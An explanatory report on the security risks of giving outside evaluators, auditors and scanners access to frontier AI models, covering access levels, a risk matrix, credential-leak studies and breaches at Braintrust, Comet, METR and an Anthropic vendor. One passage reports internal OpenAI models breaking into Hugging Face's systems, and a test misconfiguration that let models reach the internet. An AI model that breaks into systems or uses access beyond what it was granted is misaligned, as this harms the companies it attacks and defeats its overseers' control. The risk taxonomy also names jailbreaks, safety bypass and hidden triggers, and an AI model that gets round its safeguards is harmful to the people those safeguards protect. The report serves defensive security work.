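# Security risks of giving evaluators, auditors and scanners access to AI models

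## What evaluators, auditors and scanners are given access to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build the most capable AI models let outside organisations test those models before and after release. The testers look for deceptive behaviour, ways around the models' safeguards, and dangerous abilities such as giving useful help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They need accounts, confidential documents and sometimes a view of the model's inner workings, all of which would be valuable to a thief. Outside testing may open new routes to a developer's secrets, or it may add very little risk, since employees, suppliers and customers can already reach many of the same things.

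The field is young and small. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, names METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as organisations in the field. METR measures how much work a model can carry out by itself, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025.

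In this report, an evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. It must be able to run the model, often thousands of times, and read its outputs. Some tests also require changes, such as training the model further on harmful examples or switching off the filters around it, to learn what a determined misuser could get out of it. An auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, mostly by reading policies, incident reports, internal test results and records of who did what on which machine. Auditors may run their own tests but seldom need to alter anything. A scanning service is automated software that inspects code, packages or model files for flaws and malware. It needs to read those files but not to query the model. However, it often runs where it could reach passwords that grant broad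 access.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Most outside tests still happen remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the evaluator queries a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The paper contrasts this with an embedded assessment, in which evaluators work within the developer's organization, typically in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents.

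Outside assessment begins with a contract. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the published contract excerpts define confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs and the assessor's own work product. An evaluator therefore holds confidential information from its first query. The developer may also control who takes part. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week project starting in early December 2026. OpenAI must approve each visiting staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

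Next the developer issues credentials, also called secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them act as an authorised user. For remote testing the credential is usually an API key, a long string of characters that the evaluator's software sends with each request. The developer cannot tell from the key whether the sender is the evaluator or someone who copied it. The developer keeps the register of accounts and can cancel a key, but the evaluator stores the key itself, often in several places, such as laptops, test servers and the settings of automated scripts. Keys also come with a usage budget. OpenAI subsidises some assessors with API credits, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided it with access and tokens (here the units of text by which developers measure use, not login tokens).

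The evaluator then assembles its test code. A program called a harness sends tasks to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and marks the answers. Evaluators rarely write all of this code themselves. They download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software maintained by strangers, and keep their own code on a hosting service such as GitHub. A continuous integration (CI) workflow there builds, tests or scans the code automatically, for instance whenever somebody changes it. GitHub workflows use actions, which are reusable steps, usually written by someone else, that the workflow downloads as it runs. A workflow that launches a test of the model needs the model key, and one that publishes a finished package needs a key to the site where it is published. People who have signed no agreement with the developer therefore supply code that runs within reach of the evaluator's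 credentials.

Digests give a partial check on that code. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An evaluator that records the digest of a package it has reviewed can make its scripts refuse any other file under the same name. A version label is weaker, because on some services the publisher can move the label to a different file. But a matching digest shows only that the file hasn't changed since the evaluator recorded the digest, so a file that was already malicious then will still match.

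When the test runs, much depends on where the weights are. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model; whoever has them and suitable hardware can run it, and the developer has no switch with which to stop them. In a remote test the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator receives text. Sometimes it also receives logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before choosing one, or log-probabilities, which come from the logits by a simple formula. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

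log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j).

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every score so that the probabilities add up to one. This leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so a complete set of log-probabilities reveals almost as much as the logits do.

When a test has the model run commands or attack a mock website, the evaluator may own and configure the machines the model acts on, and the developer may have no control over them. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfiguration in one such test, run by Irregular, gave its models access to the public internet. The arrangement is reversed in on-site work such as the Transluce pilot, where OpenAI provides the devices, infrastructure and workspace and pays for the computing, though Transluce can use some of its own tools. On-site evaluators bring their code to the model, whereas in a remote test the model's answers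 are sent out to them.

Every test leaves logs of the prompts, the answers and, where the evaluator can see it, the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers). These logs may contain usable instructions for causing harm and may show which safeguards failed. Both the developer and the evaluator may keep copies. OpenAI has offered some evaluators zero-data retention, which means it does not store their queries. The test questions then stay private, and the evaluator may hold the only copy of the logs.

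Reporting gives more people access to what evaluators find. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, METR published an industry-wide report, which they had no right to approve. Transluce has agreed to tighter terms with OpenAI. It keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so both organisations will hold a complete account of a model's weak points.

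The developer closes evaluators' accounts when the evaluation ends, but the length of access varies widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. After access ends, evaluators still have whatever they saved or learned. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. In one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, the duty of confidentiality expires two years after disclosure for everything except trade secrets.

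### Access levels AL1 to AL3

"Access" covers such different arrangements that a security team can learn little from the word alone. In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box, adds | AL3: white-box, adds |
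|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries through an API; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; switching safety filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions; topics included in and excluded from training; list of safeguards | Non-public tool configurations; settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of internal tests | Contents of datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access |
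| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A helpful-only model is a version of a model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and a loss function is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Activations are the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it processes an input. Gradients show how a small change in each number inside the model would change the result.

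Black-box access at AL1 can be dangerous, because the label describes how much of the mechanism an evaluator can see, not what the model behind the API can do. A helpful-only model with its filters off would be more useful to a criminal than the log-probabilities of a public chatbot, even though access to log-probabilities belongs to a higher level. White-box access at AL3 need not involve handing over the weights. Developers can offer white-box tools through an API while keeping the parameters on their own servers, or have the evaluators come on site. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model, so there is little evidence about what goes wrong at that level.

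Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but define them differently. They place raw chain of thought at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place it at AL1, and they count full access to the weights, including the ability to rewrite them, as part of AL3. If a contract promised "AL1 access" without defining it, the parties could disagree about whether the evaluator may read the model's chain of thought.

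Embedded work is hard to place on the scale, because evaluators who work on site do not necessarily get deep access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating an incident in which internal models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved or directly view the relevant infrastructure data. Transluce describes its access as privileged but not comparable to an employee's. In the paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to come across more sensitive material than remote ones, some of it by accident. They also expect developers to guard that material better, since they can supervise visitors and limit what leaves the premises.

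These arrangements are becoming more common. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first participants. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late for some of the most serious risks.

### The RUSI taskforce's Access–Risk Matrix

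RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce has made the fullest public attempt to match kinds of access with kinds of harm. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts in all, from evaluators, AI companies, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Google supported the project. The resulting paper covers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by regulators or police.

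The taskforce settled on seven categories of risk. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a developer's data and methods to build something similar. Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model, through poisoned training data, a hidden trigger or the removal of safety controls, and it affects every later user. A jailbreak or other safety bypass gets around the model's safeguards without changing the model. Accidental exposure results from an error or a weak procedure and doesn't require an adversary. Credential compromise is the use of a stolen key or login, and access persistence is the abuse of access that stays open after the authorised period. Weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, is treated as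 a possible outcome rather than a category.

The matrix pairs these categories with the types of access. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully but is not the main mechanism, and "low" means that its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash means that the pairing has no rating.

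| Type of access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
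| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Write access to a model's internals is rated the riskiest, with four high ratings, because it lets an adversary alter the model's behaviour directly. Hurel and colleagues rank query access and evaluation data as the least risky overall, although configuration access looks less risky by a simple count, since it has no high ratings. Query access has one high rating, for jailbreaks, because people jailbreak a model by querying it. Developers also invite safeguard testers to do this.

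The paper identifies credential compromise and access persistence as risks that amplify the others at every level, and it treats managing and revoking credentials as a core protection for any evaluation. The ratings in its matrix are consistent with this, except that the row for environment and tools has no rating for credential compromise. This looks like an oversight, because elsewhere the paper includes authentication tokens in that type of access and lists credential compromise among its risks. A larger gap is that no row covers the evaluator's own build system, including its packages, CI workflows and scanning services, so the matrix gives no guidance on that stage of the pipeline.

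The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and reported incidents, and the paper describes them as indicative and open to reclassification. Some of the threats are hypothetical attacks that current designs would allow but nobody has documented. The experts included people from AI companies and from evaluators, who have opposite interests in how dangerous access appears, so the ratings may be balanced or may only average opposing biases. The most important limitation is that most of the paper's real-world examples have nothing to do with evaluation.

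### Added risk and existing risk

Those examples are more useful for showing the risks developers face anyway from customers, staff and suppliers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying. The US Department of Justice charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software behind the company's AI training. Suppliers were the weak point in the other two cases. Thieves took login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot from the software firm Salesloft, and used them to copy large volumes of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce systems. A contractor left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone who found it.

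The closest case to a leak through evaluation access is that of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The access itself made the leak possible because the researchers received the weights, which a developer cannot revoke.

Evaluator access adds a risk only if that risk exceeds what the developer already bears from its staff, its customers, and its cloud and other suppliers. The matrix rates how much a type of access helps an attacker, regardless of how many other people have the same access, so a high rating alone does not show that evaluator access adds risk.

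The risk assessment therefore depends on whom the evaluator is compared with. An evaluator who queries a released model is comparable to a customer, and a thief who steals that evaluator's key gets roughly what a subscription would buy. The same can be true of some grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues point out that customers could already fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. An evaluator working inside the company is comparable to a contractor. Under its security terms for subcontractors whose staff work with its systems and confidential data, OpenAI requires central management of the laptops and servers used for the work and reserves the right to further checks on staff before they get access.

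The risk of giving out a key depends on how many people already hold one, as well as on the kind of access it gives. Public models have so many keys in circulation that one more hardly changes the odds that somebody loses one. Customers don't have keys to an unreleased model without its safety training. Only some of the developer's own staff, and perhaps a few suppliers, can reach such a model, so giving a key to an outside organisation, with its own laptops, scripts and downloaded packages, raises the odds of a loss by more.

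## How often credentials leak from code and build systems

Evaluators write and share software, and programmers often leave keys where strangers can find them. Usually, a programmer types a key into a file to get a program working, then publishes the file with the rest of the project. Researchers have measured how often this happens, first on GitHub and later in other places where programmers share their work.

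### Early studies of GitHub and Docker Hub

GitHub stores each project in a repository, which holds the files and a history of saved changes, called commits. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, made the first large study of keys in public repositories. They searched newly published files for almost six months, from October 2017 to April 2018, and a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories. They looked only for private cryptographic keys and for API keys from 11 platforms, such as Google and Amazon, whose keys have a recognisable format. Even so, they found 201,642 distinct secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. They read the code around a sample of 240 and estimated that 89% of the secrets were sensitive. The rest included keys that software libraries contain for their own tests. New files took a median of 20 seconds to appear in GitHub's search results, so a programmer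 who noticed the mistake had very little time to correct it.

Credentials also leak through container images, which package a program with the other software it needs and which programmers share on sites such as Docker Hub. For *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023), Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues examined 337,171 images and found secrets in 8.5% of them, with 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets in total. They then scanned the internet and found 275,269 servers using the leaked private keys to identify themselves.

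### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent counts come from companies that sell secret detection or other security products and benefit if the problem looks big. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), programmers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub repositories in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The company calls this the largest yearly jump it has recorded. But public commits grew by 43% in the same year, so secrets per commit fell slightly.

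Leaks of keys for AI services grew by 81%, to 1,275,105. Leaks of keys for Weights & Biases, which teams use to record training runs and test results, rose by 114%. Some of this growth may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Some popular setup guides show users how to put their keys in these files.

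GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of public repositories and in 32.2% of internal ones. It thinks this is because programmers take less care with code they expect to stay private. The internal figure presumably comes from companies that use its product, and they may not be typical.

In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published its *Exposure Report* on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz left out the few with no presence on GitHub and found verified leaks at 65% of the rest. It searched more deeply than an ordinary scan does, reading old commits, deleted copies of repositories, workflow logs and employees' personal repositories. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public repositories. At another, a deleted copy of a repository contained a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. The 65% counts companies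 with at least one leak, so it doesn't measure what share of their keys leaked, and a company with more programmers has more chances to be counted.

Flare, another security company, scanned Docker Hub for a month in late 2025 and found more than 10,000 images with leaked secrets (*Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*). Cloud Native Now reported that keys for AI models were the most common kind, with almost 4,000 exposed.

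In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) looked for keys to AI services in 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, where developers put AI models online behind a simple web page. They found 3,418 different keys in the code or container images of 4,846 apps, or about one app in 200. Hugging Face's secret scanner had missed many of these keys. Replicate had left one of its own Hugging Face tokens in the image of an official app, and the same token was in the images of 76 other apps.

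Some developers who followed the official advice on storing keys may still have leaked them. Anyone could read the logs of public apps on Hugging Face, so an app that printed its key while running exposed it. The researchers used software that flagged 936 apps for this. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94, which suggests about 176 real cases among the 936.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and tested the ones they found. They identified 1,748 working keys, including 181 for OpenAI. Most of the keys were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those cases involved bundles, which build tools assemble from many source files before a site goes live. A scan of the source code alone could miss these keys. The 119 working GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, and 20 of the tokens could also be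 used to change CI workflows. With one of those 20, a thief could read an organisation's code and change what its build system runs.

GitGuardian has also counted the secrets on build machines, using data from an attack called Shai-Hulud 2. The attackers planted malicious packages on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code, and the packages collected secrets from machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines, 59% of which were CI runners (machines that carry out CI workflows). It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets.

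### Strings, secrets and live keys

Scanners begin by looking for strings in a known format. Amazon's access key identifiers, for example, all start with the same four letters. This method works well only when the format is distinctive. Demir and colleagues' scanner picked out about 2 million strings, including 1.9 million supposed GitHub tokens. Its pattern for those tokens matched any 40-character string made of the kind of characters also used in digests and tracking codes.

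Another method is to test whether a string looks random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = − Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A string of 16 identical characters scores 0, and a string of 16 different ones scores 4. Ordinary text repeats letters and tends to score lower than a key. Meli and colleagues rejected any candidate whose entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for its type. They also rejected candidates that contained a common word of five or more letters, or a run such as AAAA or ABCD, since people type those when they make up an example key. None of these tests can reliably separate a key from a digest, which looks just as random.

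The surest way to test whether a leaked key works is to send the service a harmless request with it, such as a query about which account it belongs to, and see whether the request is accepted. Meli et al. and Dahlmanns et al. decided against this on ethical grounds, because it means using somebody else's key. The test also misses keys that worked last week but no longer do, and many services have no such check. GitGuardian has 1.3 million secrets that it cannot validate and rates 17,000 of them as critical.

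Real keys are rare among all the strings in a body of code, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If π is the share of strings that are real secrets, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of the other strings that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Consider a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 strings that contains 1,000 real secrets. A detector that catches 95% of the secrets and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other strings gives 950 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are real. Catching every secret would raise that share to just 17%, while cutting the rate of false flags to 0.05% would raise it to 66%. If 40% of the 950 detected secrets still work, a company could report the same scan as finding 5,945 matches, 950 secrets or 380 working secrets.

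The published studies differ in just this way:

| Study | Matches or copies | Different secrets | Shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues, public GitHub | 575,456 | 201,642 | Not tested |
| Dahlmanns and colleagues, API secrets in images | 12.6 million | 3,158 | Not tested |
| Demir and colleagues, websites | About 2 million | – | 1,748 |
| GitGuardian, machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2 | 294,842 | 33,185 | At least 3,760 |
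| GitGuardian, MCP configuration files | – | 24,008 | 2,117 |

Tests of secret detection tools show a trade-off between missed secrets and false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine tools on SecretBench, a public collection of 818 repositories with 97,479 hand-labelled candidate strings. Of those strings, 15,084 were true secrets, of which only 4,457 were distinct. GitHub's scanner was right in 75% of its alarms but caught just 6% of the secrets. Gitleaks, a free tool, caught 88%, but fewer than half of its alarms were right.

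These error rates also depend on the text being scanned. TruffleHog, another free tool and the one Demir and colleagues used, caught 52% of the secrets in Basak and colleagues' test, but 94% in *IssueGuard* (2026), which tested it on issue reports that users file on GitHub. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), which used artificial keys, TruffleHog's detection rate rose from 67% to 100% as the researchers changed what else was in the file. It caught every Amazon key that had its matching secret beside it and none that stood alone.

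A vendor's count of leaked secrets can change even when the leaks themselves have not. GitGuardian originally counted 23.8 million new secrets for 2024, but now gives about 21 million after improving its filter for false alarms and reprocessing the older data. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that such a figure is a vendor's measurement, not a census, because it depends on which kinds of secret the detectors cover and how the vendor treats duplicates.

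### How long leaked keys keep working

Anyone who has copied a key from a web page can keep using it after it is removed from the page, until the owner or the service revokes it. On GitHub, a removed key usually also stays in the repository's history. Of the secrets that Meli and colleagues tracked, 81% were still publicly visible after 16 days. None of the owners who removed a secret but kept the repository had erased the secret from its history.

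Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the leaked keys, then checked every day for two weeks whether the keys were still exposed and whether they still worked. The number of exposures fell by 50%, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. Exposures of OpenAI keys fell fastest, by 71%. After almost six months, owners had revoked about 44% of the keys, but the number of exposures had risen again, probably because some owners had accidentally republished keys. Flare saw a similar gap on Docker Hub, where about a quarter of the developers removed the secret within 48 hours but three-quarters of those left the key active, according to IBTimes UK's *Docker Hub Images Leak Auth Keys*.

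Some leaked keys keep working for years. GitGuardian regularly retests secrets that it confirmed as valid in 2022, and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% a year later. In its headline, the company applies the 64% figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, which is a much stronger claim because many of those secrets were never confirmed as valid.

Demir and colleagues found that keys had been public for 12 months on average. This probably overstates how long a typical leak lasts. They started with keys that still worked in September 2025 and checked old copies of the same websites, so a key that its owner had revoked within a week was unlikely to be in the sample.

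A leaked evaluator's key should stay valid for less time than most of these. Companies often leave a leaked key active because their products would break without it. Few things depend on an evaluator's key, so the developer can cancel it with little disruption. But the developer has to find out about the leak first, and almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies either failed to reach them or got no response. If the key opens an unreleased model, a thief could also do a lot with only a few days of access.

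### How evaluators' work resembles the settings studied

No published study appears to sample evaluators as a group, so the case for applying these findings to them rests on their working habits. Many researchers use notebooks, documents that mix code with its output, and share them with colleagues. Wiz found keys for LangSmith, a service for monitoring AI applications, in notebooks and other files. Some of the keys gave access to the account of LangChain, the company that makes LangSmith.

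Evaluators also publish test code so that others can repeat their results. If they make a private repository public, its whole history becomes public too, including any key deleted from the current files. GitGuardian's figures suggest that private code is more likely than public code to contain a key. Containers are useful for tests in which a model runs commands, because each attempt can begin from the same state, but an evaluator who shares the container image also shares any key left inside it.

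Apps can leak their users' keys through logs. Gu and colleagues found 138 apps that logged credentials entered by users. One was VARCO Arena, from the South Korean company NCSOFT, which logged users' OpenAI keys. Its name suggests that it is a tool for comparing models. An evaluator who pasted a developer's key into an app like that could have it exposed without making any mistake in their own code. Staff also send each other keys in chat messages and support tickets, and 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside companies in 2025 occurred entirely outside code.

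Software that runs in a CI workflow can expose keys used in the same workflow, even if developers are careful about what they publish. In March 2026, for example, attackers compromised the scanner Trivy, and Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned users that their CI secrets might have been exposed. Using AI to write test code seems to add less risk of leaks than it did. Over all of 2025, GitGuardian found leaked secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all commits, but by December the tool's rate had fallen to the human level.

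Consulting firms are probably the closest comparison in the data because, like evaluators, they hold credentials that belong to several clients. GitGuardian linked 1,834 serious leaks to developers at 13 such firms, and five of the firms accounted for 72% of the leaks. If evaluators vary as much, an AI developer would learn more from checking how an evaluator stores its keys than from any industry average.

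Evaluators might leak credentials less often than consultants, because they are small, work under strict contracts and sometimes specialise in security, or more often, because they write a lot of experimental code in a hurry and publish much of it. The published rates don't show which is true, because they are calculated per repository, image or company, not per key. AI developers are better placed to find out, because they know how many keys they have issued to evaluators. They could publish how many of those keys they had to cancel because of a leak.

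## Breaches through evaluation vendors and contractors

Most keys leak because of a programmer's mistake, but attackers can also break into a company that stores keys for many clients, or use a contractor's login to reach a model directly. In the spring of 2026, the first seems to have happened at the testing platform Braintrust and the second at a vendor working for Anthropic. There is no sign that the intruders obtained a model's weights in either case.

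### Braintrust's store of customer keys

Braintrust sells software that other companies use to test and monitor their AI applications. To run a test, the software has to send requests to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, and often to a second model that grades the answers. Customers therefore store their API keys with Braintrust, including keys that belong to a whole organisation.

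On 4 May 2026, Braintrust received a report of suspicious behaviour and discovered that hackers had entered one of its Amazon Web Services cloud accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. The account probably gave them access to customers' keys. Braintrust locked the account, replaced its internal secrets and emailed customers the next day, advising all of them to replace any organisation-level key they had stored with it.

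*Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Braintrust's notice, which confirmed that the breach had affected one customer. Three others had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models, which Braintrust was still investigating. These figures come from the first few days and could omit customers whose keys the hackers had copied but not yet used, or had used too little for anyone to notice.

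Braintrust told customers to delete or revoke their old keys, enter new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change. Customers who deleted a key from Braintrust's settings page also had to revoke it at the company that issued it.

An intruder with a provider key can query any model the key covers, and the customer gets the bill. If the key has broad permissions, the intruder may also be able to read files or use fine-tuned models in the customer's account. The weights stay on the provider's servers. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that the exposed keys probably belonged to companies such as Dropbox, Stripe and Cloudflare. Those companies were presumably testing their own products, so most of the keys probably worked only for models that anyone can pay to use. Blasco also said that every testing tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse"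 and therefore a target.

*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar breach in October at Comet, which makes a testing platform called Opik. An intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights, but a flaw in Opik's provider settings let the intruder take 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Comet said that no customer keys were affected. It learned of the problem from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity.

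An evaluator could avoid relying on a vendor's security by running Opik, which is open source, on its own machines. But Brinsa points out that a standard installation has no login, so the evaluator has to control who can reach it over the network.

Other kinds of AI tools also store keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of its users. The damage depends on what the vendor stores. Intruders who broke into Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's website for developers, got limited data about some users but, according to OpenAI, no API keys or passwords.

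### The theft of a key from METR

Unlike Braintrust and Comet, which sell testing software, METR evaluates models itself and has access to unreleased ones. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its API keys in March 2026. A researcher had put an app for managing AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the app, got the key from one of the agents and used the key for three weeks.

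The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. METR took a long time to notice because it regularly runs very large tests, which often produce strange errors. Some users of its dashboard could not see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding its rate limits, and seeing these might have alerted someone. METR also had no bill to check and no way at the time to set a spending limit on that key. Thieves may therefore be able to hide heavy use more easily on an evaluator's key than on an ordinary customer's.

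The stolen key worked only for public models. METR uses separate barriers to protect its more valuable credentials, which give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards and hidden chains of thought. This researcher had no access to those credentials, so the attacker could not reach them. METR explained in February 2026 that its internal systems check authorisation on every request to a model, and that its researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to use.

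METR came closer to losing sensitive material in May. Someone warned it that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. At the same time, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. The website's database was supposed to exclude data from sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some. METR took the vulnerable service offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher eventually found.

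METR believes the attackers did not discover the bug and that nobody stole sensitive information in either incident. Its outside security consultant checked the findings on the March theft. The May attack is better evidence that evaluators attract thieves, because those attackers targeted METR specifically, while the March attacker seems to have been looking for any exposed AI app.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

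Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had also been using the model.

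Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, it also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment.

The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on documents and an anonymous source. The source said that the group gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. One person involved worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group made an educated guess about the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named the addresses of other models, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,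 2026) adds that the guess drew on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but they can't show that the group never used it for hacking. Anthropic or the vendor might be able to check this if they kept logs of the group's queries.

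Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation or named the vendor. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quotes the *Financial Review* as saying that AI companies often hire contractors to test models, but that nobody knew which vendor this was. The case therefore shows that a developer can lose control of a restricted model through a supplier, but not that an evaluator was responsible.

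It is also unclear which control failed. A hidden web address gives little protection, so the system behind it should have checked whether each user had permission to use Mythos. If the contractor's job did not involve the model, the account had too much access. Otherwise, the permissions may have been correct, and the failure was that an authorised person let others in.

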